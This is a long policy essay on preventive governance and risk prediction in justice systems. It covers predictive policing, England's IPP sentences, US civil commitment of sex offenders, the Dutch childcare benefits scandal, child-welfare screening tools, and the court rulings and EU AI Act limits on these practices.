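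The R Street Institute puts predictive policing in its "adopt with caution" category. It concludes that the record of forecasts about people depends almost entirely on how agencies act on them, which fits the trials well. It also sees a pattern in which open methods work and secretive commercial products don't, citing risk terrain modelling, which maps features that tend to attract crime, such as liquor stores and vacant buildings, as a favourable example. But the model that Shreveport's police built themselves made no detectable difference. The more important advantage of risk terrain modelling may be that it suggests a remedy. If a vacant building is the problem, the city can board it up without stopping or searching anyone.

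### A better flag with the same visit

If AI gives police more accurate flags but no better way to respond to them, the likely result is more enforcement and little prevention. Officers who get a list without a plan will visit, check and arrest people, because they already know how to do that, and AI would make the checking less work.

The evidence that forecasts about people lead to more enforcement is fairly strong. It comes from randomised trials of supervision in several places, and Chicago's experience also supports it. The evidence that forecasts prevent little crime is weaker, because the Chicago study was small and not randomised, and the trials of patrols could have missed modest benefits. No study described here directly tested whether a better forecast about people prevents more crime, which would require improving the forecast while keeping the response the same. The Los Angeles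 trial did roughly this for places, and doubling the share of crime inside the predicted squares had no visible effect on total crime.

Forecasts of places also give better AI its best chance of proving this prediction wrong. Visible patrols probably deter some crime, but the Los Angeles squares contained only about 4% of the crime. If an AI system could mark squares of the same size that contained 40%, the same patrols might prevent ten times as much.

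AI might also improve the response, by predicting who would benefit from a job, a therapist or a move to another neighbourhood. AI can't learn this from police records alone, because they don't show what would have happened to the same people with help. It would need results from programmes in which some flagged people received help and similar people did not. Most cities have too few programme places for everyone who needs one, and a city that filled its places by lottery, as READI did, could collect this evidence at little extra cost.

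## How preventive powers spread beyond their first targets

Chicago's police began in 2013 with a list of 426 people at high risk from gun violence. A later version of the model behind the list scored everyone officers had arrested and fingerprinted over about four years, and in 2017 the city published scores for nearly 400,000 people. Many of them had low scores, but officers could now look up each person's score.

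Criminologists call this net-widening, the extension of a control measure to people whom officials would previously have left alone. In the best-known account, *Visions of Social Control* (1985), the sociologist Stanley Cohen argued that community programmes meant to keep offenders out of prison had often taken in people who would otherwise have been let off with a warning, while the prisons stayed full.

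When the measure is detention, its size depends on two numbers:

people held = people admitted per year × average years each one stays

Suppose legislators want to hold a few frightening offenders, perhaps 50 a year, for three extra years each. At any one time, the state would be holding 150 people under the law. But a law has to describe those offenders in general terms, and if the description fits ten times as many people, the state will hold 1,500. If the officials who decide on release then keep each person twice as long because they fear one disastrous release, the number will reach 3,000 without anyone having decided on that total.

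### Ninety-nine years for nine months

In July 2000 Roy Whiting murdered eight-year-old Sarah Payne. He had been released early from a prison sentence for abducting and assaulting another girl. The Week's *Sentences of "imprisonment for public protection" (IPPs) have been widely condemned* describes the outcry as one reason the Labour government designed a new sentence, much as Polly Klaas's murder had led to California's three-strikes law.

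The Criminal Justice Act 2003 introduced Imprisonment for Public Protection (IPP) in England and Wales from April 2005. The judge set a minimum term, called the tariff, as punishment, and the prisoner then stayed in prison until the Parole Board was satisfied that the public no longer needed protection from him. After release he was on licence for at least ten years and could be sent back to prison for breaking a condition. The Court of Appeal's *R v Davis* (2026) describes IPP as in substance the same as a life sentence, yet judges considered it only after deciding that the crime did not justify one.

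The law covered 96 violent and sexual offences. A judge had to pass the sentence on an adult who had committed one of them and posed a "significant risk" of serious harm through further offences. If the defendant already had a conviction for any of 153 listed offences, the judge had to assume that he was dangerous unless this would be unreasonable. Some of these offences carried a maximum sentence of only two years, according to the Sentencing Academy's *Imprisonment for Public Protection (IPP)* (2025). The courts also read "significant" to mean "noteworthy", well short of "more likely than not", so a defendant could meet the standard even if he was unlikely to cause serious harm.

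The Home Office had expected about 900 prisoners to receive sentences of imprisonment for public protection. By March 2007 judges had passed more than 2,000, at a rate of over 100 a month (New Statesman, 2007). Under the older laws, they had passed only about 200 comparable life sentences a year. Jacobson and Hough (2010) write in *Unjust Deserts* that, as far as they know, nobody planning the sentence had looked up how often people with such records reoffended. Of the first 4,500 or so people to receive it, 34% had tariffs (minimum terms) of two years or less.

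By the end of 2009 only 94 people had left prison, about 4% of those who had served their tariffs. The Parole Board was short of time for hearings. It also wanted prisoners to have completed courses on their offending, but the prisons had too few places, and some courses excluded people with mental illness or limited intellectual ability. A man with a tariff of a few months could finish it before a place came up, and the Board would then count the missing course against him.

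In 2008 Parliament removed the presumption of dangerousness from the sentence of imprisonment for public protection (IPP), let judges decide whether to impose the sentence, and in most cases required a tariff, or minimum term, of at least two years. It abolished IPP from 3 December 2012, by which time judges had imposed 8,711 of these sentences. Neither change applied to people already serving one.

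The Ministry of Justice's *Offender management* (2026) gives the number of IPP prisoners who have never been released:

| Date | Never released |
|---|---|
| June 2005 | 24 |
| June 2008 | 4,461 |
| June 2012 | 6,078 |
| June 2016 | 3,998 |
| June 2020 | 1,969 |
| June 2024 | 1,132 |
| September 2026 | 832 |

These figures leave out people who were released and then recalled to prison. The Ministry of Justice's *Offender management statistics quarterly* (2026) counts 1,415 recalled prisoners on 30 June 2026 and 856 who had never been released, for a total of 2,271. Among the never-released prisoners who had served their tariffs, about eight in ten were at least ten years past the end of their tariff.

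Jay Davis was 19 when a judge gave him an IPP with a minimum term of just over eight months in October 2006. He first left prison in 2021. In April 2026 the Court of Appeal replaced his sentence with 18 months' imprisonment, which he had served many times over. Niki Haycock should never have received an IPP, because the law did not cover his offences. He spent nearly 18 years too long in prison before the courts corrected the error (Rozenberg, 2026, *Flaw in the IPP system*).

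The prisons minister, Lord Timpson (2026), in *Prisoners*, reported 92 self-inflicted deaths, a category somewhat broader than suicide, among IPP prisoners between 2005 and 2025, and another 44 among people on licence between April 2019 and March 2025. Six of the deaths in prison were in 2012, when over 6,000 people were serving the sentence there, and eight were in 2022, when fewer than 3,000 were. Such small numbers vary a lot by chance, but IPP prisoners also harm themselves more often than other prisoners. The Prisoners' Advice Service's *Rate of self-harm for IPP prisoners 54% higher* gives 1,290 incidents per 1,000 IPP prisoners in 2025, against 837 per 1,000 across all prisons.

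### The release that goes wrong

Many people remained under Imprisonment for Public Protection (IPP) sentences long after Parliament abolished them, partly because successive governments kept the Parole Board's test for release. The Justice Committee's *Imprisonment for Public Protection (IPP) sentences are irredeemably flawed* (2022) called for courts to resentence all of them. It counted 608 people who were a decade past their tariffs, including 188 whose tariffs had been two years or less. The Conservative government refused. Its Labour successor also kept the test, and a minister told the Lords that it could not take "any steps that would put the public at risk", according to Hansard's *IPP Sentences* (2025).

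No release can meet that standard. Suppose each of the 832 people had only a 1% chance of committing a grave crime after release, independently of the others. About eight would be expected to do so, and the chance that none would is about one in 4,300. A minister who freed them all would almost certainly face terrible headlines about at least one such crime, and the press would not report on the roughly 824 people who committed none.

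The government's caution has some basis. Jacobson and Hough accepted that some IPP prisoners remained a serious danger, and after two decades of parole hearings the people still inside probably include many of the hardest cases. But people who committed the same offences after 2012 leave prison under the ordinary rules, and many of them are dangerous too. IPP prisoners are still inside because of both their risk and the date of their conviction.

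Ministers have found it easier to end controls on people who have already been released. *Correspondence from Lord Timpson, Minister for Prisons, Probation and Reducing Reoffending* (2026) records that a 2024 reform automatically ended 1,742 licences on a single day, and the number of people serving the sentence in the community has since fallen by more than two-thirds. The law set the condition, so no official had to approve each case.

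David Blunkett, the home secretary who introduced IPP, has called it his "biggest regret" in government. In August 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to end the sentence during the current Parliament, and his justice secretary promised legislation soon afterwards, according to the Law Gazette. Burnham made the promise in the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister blocks hundreds more criminals from sentencing changes* (2026), which is mostly about keeping other prisoners inside for longer. Overcrowding had forced the government to plan earlier releases for many people, and the announcement described it as unjust to keep holding IPP prisoners while more recent serious offenders had their time in prison cut. Overcrowding therefore seems to have helped a reform that a decade of arguments about fairness had not achieved.

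### Commitment after the sentence ends

Some American states hold people after they have served their sentences. In 1989 Earl Shriner, a former prisoner in Washington State, abducted and mutilated a seven-year-old boy. Officials had known he was dangerous but had failed to have him committed to hospital. In response, the state passed a law in 1990 allowing the civil commitment of "sexually violent predators". Another nineteen states and the federal government now have similar laws, and the Williams Institute at UCLA counted more than 6,000 people held under such laws in 2020.

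The process usually starts as a prisoner with a sexual conviction nears release. Officials review his file, and a prosecutor can ask a court to commit him. The state must show that he has a mental abnormality or personality disorder that makes him likely to commit further sexual violence. Its experts often use the Static-99R, a ten-item checklist that includes his age, his past sexual offences and whether any victim was a stranger. Apart from his age, almost nothing on it can improve while he is detained. Commitment has no fixed end, though courts or hospitals review it periodically.

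In Minnesota, a single crime quickly changed whom officials sought to detain. In 2003 Alfonso Rodriguez kidnapped and killed a student, Dru Sjodin, six months after leaving prison. Officials had considered him for civil commitment and decided against it. Having seen what could happen if they used the statute sparingly, they began referring far more prisoners to prosecutors, though the law itself had not changed. The number detained rose from about 200 to more than 700 by 2015.

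By 2015 the programme had run for two decades without fully discharging anyone. In 2013 a proposal to move one detainee, a serial rapist, to supervised housing became a political issue, and Governor Mark Dayton ordered officials to oppose further releases until the legislature acted. The programme has fully discharged people since 2015, but slowly.

Few of these men are released, so there is little evidence about what they would do outside. Cheryl Milloy, of the Washington State Institute for Public Policy, followed 135 men whom officials had recommended for commitment but whom prosecutors did not try to commit. She reported in 2007 that courts convicted 23% of them of a new felony sex offence within six years. In California, the psychologist Jesus Padilla followed 93 men who left a state hospital without completing treatment. Over about five years, police rearrested six of them, or 6.5%,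 for a new sexual offence involving contact. Officials stopped his study before he could finish it, according to a 2018 account by Tamara Lave and Franklin Zimring.

The high Washington figure suggests that the screening picks out men who are more dangerous than most sex offenders. Both figures miss crimes that victims never reported. Still, more than three-quarters of the Washington men had no such conviction after six years. Committing all 135 would have meant holding over a hundred of them for at least that long to prevent the offences of the other 31. Lave and the economist Justin McCrary compared states with and without these laws and found no detectable effect on sex crime. This is unsurprising, because the men a state singles out as they leave prison account for a small share of such crime.

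### Parents who owed everything

Preventive scoring can spread the same way outside prisons. In 2013 Dutch journalists reported that a gang had brought Bulgarians to the Netherlands for brief visits to register addresses and claim benefits. Politicians demanded tougher checks, and the tax authority, which also paid childcare allowances, began scrutinizing ordinary families.

The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to score applications for childcare allowance and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official for review. Amnesty International explained in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model treated non-Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, and that the official received no explanation of the score. Investigators also targeted every customer of childminding agencies they suspected. They assumed that about 80% of these parents were cheating, a positive predictive value they had not measured.

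A parent who left out a signature or failed to pay a small part of the childcare costs could have to repay the whole allowance, often tens of thousands of euros. Officials refused instalment plans to parents they labelled deliberate or grossly negligent offenders. Families lost homes and jobs. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later. The state has since recognized tens of thousands of parents as victims.

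The model was only partly to blame. Many victims came to the authority's attention through their childminding agency, and the all-or-nothing repayments resulted from how officials and courts interpreted the law. With the same repayment rule, a fairer model would still have ruined people over small mistakes, though it might have spread the damage more evenly.

The Dutch affair also lacked the high cost that eventually became an argument against IPP. A prison place costs a government tens of thousands of pounds a year. A demand for repayment costs almost nothing to send and brings in money if the parent pays, so the authority had no financial reason to pursue only the fraudsters it had first worried about.

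### A score for every call about a child

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, uses a risk model more cautiously. Since 2016 its Family Screening Tool has scored reports of possible child abuse or neglect to help call screeners decide whether to send an investigator. The tool uses county records, including those on jail, welfare benefits, mental health treatment and earlier reports, to estimate the chance that the county will remove the child from home within two years if it investigates. Scores range from 1 to 20, and the county investigates the reports with the highest scores unless a supervisor overrules them.

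Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University evaluated the tool for the county in 2019. They found that screeners became modestly better at identifying children who turned out to need further help, without a general increase in investigations, and that racial gaps in case openings narrowed. A randomised trial of a similar tool in Colorado, by Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, was more encouraging, finding substantially fewer hospital visits for injuries among children whose caseworkers could see the score. This is better evidence of prevented harm than the police trials produced, perhaps because caseworkers can do more to help a neglected child than police can do to protect a block by patrolling it.

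Critics have concentrated on the data the tool uses. Virginia Eubanks argued in *Automating Inequality* (2018) that it subjects poor families to more scrutiny because they use public services. The county's records include a parent's visits to a public clinic but not to a private therapist. In 2023 researchers from the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group pointed out that some factors record whether a person has *ever* been in jail or used certain services. A mother's addiction treatment can therefore stay on record permanently, even after she recovers.

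In 2022 Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University estimated that following the scores alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which the county investigated Black and white children. The screeners' decisions reduced it to 9%. The county reasonably replied that it had never meant the tool to decide alone, but this means the tool's fairness depends on screeners continuing to disagree with it. They have sometimes done this well. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that when a technical fault produced some wrong scores, screeners were less likely to follow those than the correct ones.

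The county's limited number of investigators seems to have kept the tool from expanding investigations. Sending an investigator to one home leaves less capacity for another, so a score mostly changes which families are investigated first. But in 2020 the county extended predictive scoring from children somebody had reported to nearly every baby when it started Hello Baby. The program uses a related model to decide which families with newborns should get the most intensive offer of support. Parents can opt out, and the county says that it does not use these scores for investigations, but only its promise prevents that use.

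### Powers that stayed small or ended

Preventive powers do not always spread. Britain introduced control orders in 2005 so that ministers could restrict terrorism suspects whom they could not prosecute, using curfews, tags and limits on whom they met. Only 52 people had been under one by the time the government replaced the orders in 2011, and the replacement has usually covered fewer than ten people at once. Control orders were as intrusive as almost anything described here, and the fear behind them was at least as strong. But a minister had to make a case about each person and could not rely on a presumption about a whole category of people. A judge reviewed each case, and the security services had to use scarce staff to watch each person under an order.

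Thirty American states have never passed a sexually violent predator law, and no state has passed one since New York in 2007. Pennsylvania's law applies only to people who committed their offences as juveniles and are about to age out of the juvenile system, so its programme has stayed small.

Officials have also shut scoring systems down. Chicago's police stopped using their list in 2019. Illinois dropped a child-protection model in 2017 after it rated more than 4,000 children as having at least a 90% chance of death or serious injury within two years, but failed to flag several who died. Amsterdam built a model to select welfare applications for investigation and worked hard to remove its bias, but abandoned it in 2023 when a pilot showed new bias and no clear improvement over caseworkers.

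All three systems were advisory, so ending them didn't require anyone to release a named person whom the state had called dangerous. Ending IPP or Minnesota's programme did. That probably explains more about their survival than the quality of their predictions, since the Illinois model was hardly worse than the presumption in the 2003 Act.

Risk tools have also accompanied falling prison numbers. New Jersey's jail population fell by 44% when the state adopted a risk score and nearly abolished money bail. The number of people in American state and federal prisons fell by about a fifth between 2009 and the early 2020s, while such tools became common. Lower crime and changes in drug sentencing may explain most of that decline, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that scoring people always leads to locking more of them up. New Jersey's law made detention difficult, unlike the IPP law, which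 required it.

### When watching becomes cheap

The need for staff and cells has limited every power in this history except the Dutch one. Minnesota's legislative auditor calculated in 2011 that detaining a person in the state's programme cost about $120,000 a year, at least three times as much as prison. Britain's security services could follow only a few suspects around the clock.

AI would make it much cheaper to watch people. At £50,000 a year each, £50 million pays for 1,000 prison places. If software that followed someone's location, messages and spending cost £500 a year, the same money would cover 100,000 people. The British government already plans to tag everyone leaving prison by default, and software that reads the tag data would make it practical to act on far more of it.

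The cost of responding falls more slowly. If each of those 100,000 people set off one alert a month and an officer spent an hour on each alert, the work would take 1.2 million hours a year, or about 800 full-time officers. Alerts that lead to prison also require cells. In the first half of 2026, prisons in England and Wales took in 25,531 people on recall and released 25,255, according to the Howard League's *More people were recalled to prison than released* (2026). If a system found more breaches, prisons would soon run out of space, and officials would have to ignore some breaches or release other prisoners.

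An agency can avoid that limit by choosing responses that need neither staff nor cells, such as using software to extend a curfew, ban a person from part of a city or stop a benefit payment. Low-cost monitoring is therefore most likely to spread where penalties also cost little to impose, as with those on Dutch parents, and its targets may be people who have had no contact with the prison system.

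Cheap monitoring could also shrink detention. A Parole Board that would never release an IPP prisoner unsupervised might do so if software warned of trouble within the hour. Whether this happens depends on who is monitored. If 80 of every 100 people monitored would otherwise be in prison, most of them gain freedom, but if only 20 would be, the other 80 lose some. An agency can check by having judges record what they would have ordered without monitoring, though a judge who wants to use monitoring has a reason to say they would have ordered prison.

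Monitoring is easier to end than detention because it doesn't lock anyone up. But an official who ends monitoring of a man with a high risk score saves only £500, and she still faces blame if he then attacks someone. Los Angeles cited its budget when it dropped PredPol in 2020. As monitoring gets cheaper, officials will less often have a budget reason to end it.

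## Which limits have held

As budgets become a weaker restraint, limiting preventive governance will depend more on courts, legislators and outside critics, whose record so far is uneven. American courts have mostly approved of detaining and scoring people for predicted danger, while two European courts struck down data systems that were not used to detain anyone.

### Detention that is not punishment

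Under the US Constitution, the state must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt before punishing someone, cannot punish them twice for it, and cannot increase the penalty afterwards. If a court decides that a kind of detention isn't punishment, these protections don't apply.

In 1986 federal prosecutors charged Anthony Salerno, the alleged boss of the Genovese crime family, and Vincent Cafaro, an alleged captain, with racketeering. A judge ordered both men held before trial as dangerous under the 1984 bail law. The US Supreme Court upheld the law 6–3 in *United States v. Salerno* (1987). The majority reasoned that detention was lawful if Congress meant it to serve a purpose other than punishment and it wasn't excessive for that purpose. Congress had wanted to prevent crimes by people on bail, so the majority considered the detention "regulatory". They found it wasn't excessive because the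 law covered only serious charges, required a prompt hearing and clear and convincing evidence, and set deadlines for trial.

Justice Thurgood Marshall objected that the same reasoning would let Congress impose a night-time curfew on everyone without a job, and call it regulation, if it found that unemployed people commit much of the violent crime and that much of that crime happens at night. He also objected that a defendant is as innocent the day before his trial as the day after his acquittal, yet the state could hold him only on the first day. Justice John Paul Stevens agreed that the detention law was unconstitutional. He argued that if a man is dangerous enough to detain, it shouldn't matter whether a grand jury has indicted him for something else.

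Marshall's best evidence was Cafaro, who went free on bail with the government's consent after agreeing to work undercover for it. An informer may be less dangerous than a gangster, but prosecutors who can release people for cooperating can also use a prediction of danger to make them cooperate.

The US Supreme Court called detention before trial a "carefully limited exception", but in *Freedom Denied* (2022), Alison Siegler of the University of Chicago reported that federal courts were detaining about three-quarters of defendants, compared with less than a quarter in the early 1980s. Immigration cases explain part of the rise, and for many drug offenses the 1984 law also presumed that defendants should be detained. But the safeguards were weak from the start, because the government has to meet a high standard of proof for a vague claim, that no conditions of release will "reasonably assure"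 safety. A judge can be quite sure that a defendant has a 10% chance of committing a crime under any conditions of release, and detain him because she considers 10% too high.

Ten years later, in *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), the US Supreme Court extended the same reasoning to people who had finished their sentences. Kansas had first used its 1994 law on sexually violent predators against Leroy Hendricks, who was about to leave prison after serving time for molesting two boys. He had abused children repeatedly since the 1950s, and told the jury that the only sure way to stop himself was "to die". Five justices held that committing him was not punishment. They reasoned that the state was not seeking retribution, because it used his past crimes only as evidence of his condition, and that it could hardly hope to deter people who couldn't control themselves. They compared commitment to quarantine,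 which a state may impose on people with incurable infectious diseases. Kansas could therefore hold Hendricks after his sentence, under a law it had passed after his crimes.

Justice Stephen Breyer accepted that a state could commit a dangerous man with a serious disorder. But Kansas said the disorder was treatable, and had offered Hendricks no treatment until his sentence was over. Breyer thought a state that wanted to treat him would have started earlier, so the commitment looked like extra punishment. Justice Anthony Kennedy joined the majority but warned against using commitment to make up for an overly lenient plea bargain.

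The Kansas law also had strong safeguards on paper. A jury had to find beyond reasonable doubt that the man was "likely" to offend again, and the state had to prove its case again to hold him beyond a year. But jurors who are certain that each of 100 men has a 60% chance of reoffending can commit all 100, including the about 40 who would not. Annual review didn't guarantee release either. Minnesota's programme went two decades without fully discharging anyone. A federal judge ruled it unconstitutional in 2015, but an appeals court reversed the ruling in 2017.

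The European Court of Human Rights faced much the same question in *M v Germany*, the 2009 case on extended preventive detention. German law also said that this detention was not a punishment, but the court found that the men lived in ordinary prisons under nearly ordinary conditions, so it called the detention a penalty and ruled against Germany. In 2011 Germany's own constitutional court required such detention to differ clearly from prison, and the states built separate units with more therapy. Preventive detention survived, but because the European court had called it a penalty, some men went free and others got better conditions.

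### A secret score with five warnings

In 2013 Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part, but pleaded guilty to fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. A report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, the commercial risk tool, which rated him high-risk in every category. The judge ruled out probation, telling him that his history and the risk tools suggested he was "extremely high risk to re-offend", and sentenced him to six years in prison.

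The maker of COMPAS treated its formula as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he could not check whether the score was accurate, that it described a group and not him, and that it improperly took account of his sex. The Wisconsin Supreme Court (2016) rejected all three arguments. It held that Loomis could check the 21 answers about his record, such as his 12 earlier arrests, and dispute the resulting scores. The court reasoned that group data would have been a problem if the score had decided the sentence, but the score was only one of many factors. It also found that using sex made the predictions more accurate and that Loomis hadn't shown that the judge relied on it.

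Checking the answers helps a defendant much less if he can't see the formula. The Public Safety Assessment's points are public, so the 22-year-old burglary suspect described earlier could show that one wrongly recorded misdemeanor had raised his score from 4 to 5, moving him from a group with a 30% arrest rate to one with a 48% rate. Loomis could have found a similar error, but he could not have shown that it affected his score.

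The Wisconsin Supreme Court did impose limits. Judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports must also carry five warnings:

- The company keeps the method secret.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have asked whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high-risk.
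- Nobody has yet tested it on Wisconsin's population.
- Its makers did not design it for sentencing.

These limits did not help Loomis. The court concluded that the judge had given the score "little or no weight", partly because he later said he would have passed the same sentence without it. Almost any judge could say that about almost any sentence and would probably believe it.

No justice dissented. Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers. She complained that it had also refused a brief from the company that made COMPAS, though it "needed all the help it could get".

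*State v. Loomis* (2017), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that the warnings won't work because they don't say how serious the problems are. A judge who reads that studies "have raised questions" can't tell whether to treat a 60% risk as 50% or as 20%. This criticism seems right, and better warnings would require the information that the company was keeping secret. The comment also predicts that judges will anchor on the number, adjusting their own estimates towards it without noticing. This fits the court studies less well, since judges in Virginia and in Dane County, Wisconsin, often disregarded the advice they saw.

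### When secrecy counted against the state

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. It linked files from different public bodies, compared them with a risk model, and produced reports on people who seemed worth investigating. The law allowed it to use 17 categories of data. Officials could keep a risk report for two years, and no law required them to tell the person concerned.

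Several civil society groups and two individuals sued, and The Hague District Court (2020) applied Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. An interference with private life must have a basis in law, serve a legitimate aim such as the country's economic wellbeing, and be necessary in a democratic society. To be necessary, it must meet a pressing social need and strike a fair balance between the public interest and the intrusion.

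The Hague District Court accepted that fraud was a pressing need, which OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* found somewhat disappointing. The court also did not require the state to show in advance that SyRI worked. The state lost on whether the legislation struck a fair balance. It said that SyRI was just a simple decision tree, but refused to disclose the model because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. The court said it could not check the state's account. It found the use of SyRI "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" and declared that the legislation had no binding effect.

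The same kind of secrecy had hurt Loomis's case because he had to prove that the judge had misused a score the defense couldn't examine. In The Hague, the state had to justify the intrusion, so the secrecy hurt the state instead.

Three years later Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2023) ruled on police powers in the states of Hesse and Hamburg to search and link their databases automatically. Hesse's police did this with software from the American company Palantir. The judges applied the right to informational self-determination, a person's right to decide how others use information about him. Under German case law, the more an analysis can reveal about people, the stronger the grounds police need for it. DW's *German court says police use of crime data tech 'unlawful'* (2023) reports that police may use such technology only where there is an "identifiable danger". Facts must therefore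 point to a particular threat, and a general wish to prevent serious crime is not enough. The court also held that legislators must themselves limit the data and methods, and that the detailed rules police work under must be published.

Both courts judged what the law allowed instead of what officials said they were doing. The Dutch judges accepted that SyRI was not then using deep learning, but faulted the law for allowing it. bidt's *Artificial intelligence in court* explains that Hesse used only an ordinary algorithm, yet the German judges set their standards as if police would use AI, because the law's wording permitted it. This approach matters for powers that outlast the software they were written for.

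Neither ruling ended the practice. According to VOI's *German Constitutional Court Says The Use Of Automated Data Analysis By Police*, the court struck down Hamburg's provision immediately, but Hamburg's police had not yet used the technology, and Hesse had until the end of September to rewrite its law. Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023) reports that Bavaria's interior minister announced on the day of the judgment that he would draft a legal basis for his state's system. Bavaria passed that law in 2024. The Dutch parliament approved a new law on sharing data between agencies, which opponents call "Super SyRI". These newer laws contain more safeguards than the ones they followed, so the rulings mainly changed how states analyse data.

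### A ban with the word "solely" in it

The European Union went further in its AI Act. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) has banned the sale or use of AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or on an assessment of personality traits. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things like a person's behaviour, reliability or movements. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of police predicting terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status.

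The ban does not apply to AI that supports a human assessment of whether someone is involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. It also generally does not cover forecasts about places, so a European police force could still use a system like PredPol, even though such systems are prone to feedback loops. The Act also exempts national security.

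Most of the tools in this history would probably fall outside the ban. The Act classes tools that score past offending as "high-risk" systems, which it allows with duties such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight. A paper checklist that a clerk adds up is probably not an AI system. The ban would cover a model that predicted who would commit crimes from school records and home addresses, but it is much less likely to cover the same model with a single old arrest added, even though the arrest might contribute little to the score.

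Article 5(1)(d) still rules out the most ambitious form of prediction, scoring a whole population to flag people who have done nothing wrong, and this limits what AI firms can sell to European police. The ban may be harder to enforce against the police themselves, because companies risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, but each member state decides whether its public bodies can be fined. No penalty or court judgment under the ban seems to have become public. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties on high-risk systems to as late as December 2027, but left this ban unchanged.

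### Audits, budgets and embarrassment

The Los Angeles police began a programme called LASER in 2011. According to the sociologist Sarah Brayne, who studied the department, it gave people five points for gang membership, five for a violent record, five for an earlier arrest with a handgun, five for being on parole or probation, and one for every recorded contact with the police. Officers looked out for high scorers, so a high score led to more stops, and each stop could raise the score further.

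The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a local campaign group, demanded records and sued for them. In March 2019 the police commission's inspector general reported that officers had applied the criteria inconsistently and that nearly half of the people on the list had at most one arrest for violent crime. The department ended LASER the next month.

Chicago's list, which had not made the people on it any safer, lasted until November 2019, when the federal grants that had paid for it were running out. The city's inspector general did not publish his criticisms until January 2020. One was that arrests without convictions had raised people's scores. Publicity and RAND's earlier evaluation had weakened support for the list, but the timing suggests that the shrinking funding mattered at least as much as the audit.

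London police set up the Gangs Matrix after the 2011 riots. It listed people they thought belonged to gangs and graded them red, amber or green by risk of violence. Amnesty International reported in 2018 that 78% of the 3,806 people on the list were Black. Police shared it with housing, education and immigration officials, and one council leaked a copy with the names of about 200 people. That November, the data protection regulator found serious breaches of the law, and the police removed more than a thousand names over the next few years. In 2022, facing a court case from the musician Awate Suleiman and the campaign group UNJUST, they conceded that the Matrix had operated unlawfully. They closed it in February 2024 and replaced it with a "Violence Harm Assessment", which also ranks people by the harm police think they are likely to do.

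A few American cities have banned predictive policing. Santa Cruz, California, an early PredPol customer, was the first, in June 2020, although its council can allow the technology again if there is evidence that it won't perpetuate bias. New Orleans banned both predictive policing and facial recognition that December, but let police use facial recognition again in 2022 after violent crime rose. City councils can pass bans quickly, and evidently they can reverse them just as quickly when voters become frightened.

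American constitutional rights have restrained one of these programmes. In 2024 the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, settled a lawsuit by families whom deputies had repeatedly visited because of its list of predicted offenders. The office paid them $105,000 and admitted violating their rights, including the right against unreasonable searches. The families won because of what deputies did during the visits. The settlement did not resolve whether a sheriff may keep such a list if deputies leave the people on it alone.

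### Ashworth and Zedner's principles

In *Preventive Justice* (2014), the Oxford law professors Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner try to say when a state may coerce people to prevent harm. They accept that the state has a duty to protect the public, but they think preventive coercion needs safeguards as strong as those for punishment, whatever a legislature calls it. The state should begin by presuming that everyone is harmless. To detain someone, it should have to prove to an independent court that this particular person poses a serious risk of serious harm and that no milder measure would be enough. Detainees should be able to challenge the evidence, have regular reviews, and be held in conditions that are not punitive.

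Imprisonment for public protection in England failed most of these tests, since it presumed many defendants dangerous and left prisoners to show otherwise. Britain's control orders for terrorism suspects came closer to passing, because a judge reviewed each one. Use of the prison sentence grew while use of control orders stayed small, so the principles seem so far to distinguish the two cases.

The American cases fit less well. Both the federal bail law and the Kansas law provided a hearing, a lawyer, a heavy burden of proof and some form of review, yet federal detention tripled, and commitment under laws like the one in Kansas often lasts for decades. Ashworth and Zedner could fairly reply that these laws broke other principles, since courts did not insist on milder measures and Kansas held men in a wing of a prison hospital. But those principles require a judge to decide how much risk is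 too much, and a frightened judge can detain nearly everyone while following every step of the procedure.

The principles are also hard to apply to measures that affect many people slightly. SyRI could compare the records of whole neighbourhoods, and no court could hold a hearing for each resident. In the European data rulings, courts dealt with this by reviewing whether the system itself was lawful.

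### Rules that don't repeat the forecast

| Limit | What it stopped | What carried on |
|---|---|---|
| *Salerno* and *Hendricks* | Nothing | Detention for predicted danger |
| *Loomis* | Officially, sentences decided by a score | Secret scores in court |
| *M v Germany* | Retroactive extensions | Preventive detention in better conditions |
| SyRI judgment | The whole system | Data sharing under a new law |
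| German data judgment | Hamburg's power and Hesse's original one | Police analysis under narrower laws |
| Gangs Matrix challenge | The list | A new ranking of people by harm |
| LASER audit | The points system and list | Other data-led policing |

The limits in the table that stopped something applied without an official having to reassess whether a particular person was dangerous. *M v Germany* turned on the date of the crime, the Hague case on the state's refusal to explain its model, and the Baxstrom ruling on a missing procedure. The English licences ended automatically. Where somebody had to be satisfied that release was safe, as with English parole and Minnesota's commitments, fear of blame usually prevented it.

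Limits were also more likely to hold when the state bore the burden of proof. The US Supreme Court required Salerno to show that the bail law was invalid in all circumstances, which is nearly impossible. The Dutch state, by contrast, had to show that its system was fair, and it could not do so without revealing how the system worked.

Somebody also has to be able to see the whole system. A single defendant can see at most his own score, and may not know he has one. Los Angeles's inspector general could examine the entire list, and Amnesty could count who was on London's. The Dutch groups could sue without first finding someone SyRI had wrongly accused, which would have been difficult because the state didn't have to tell people it had flagged them.

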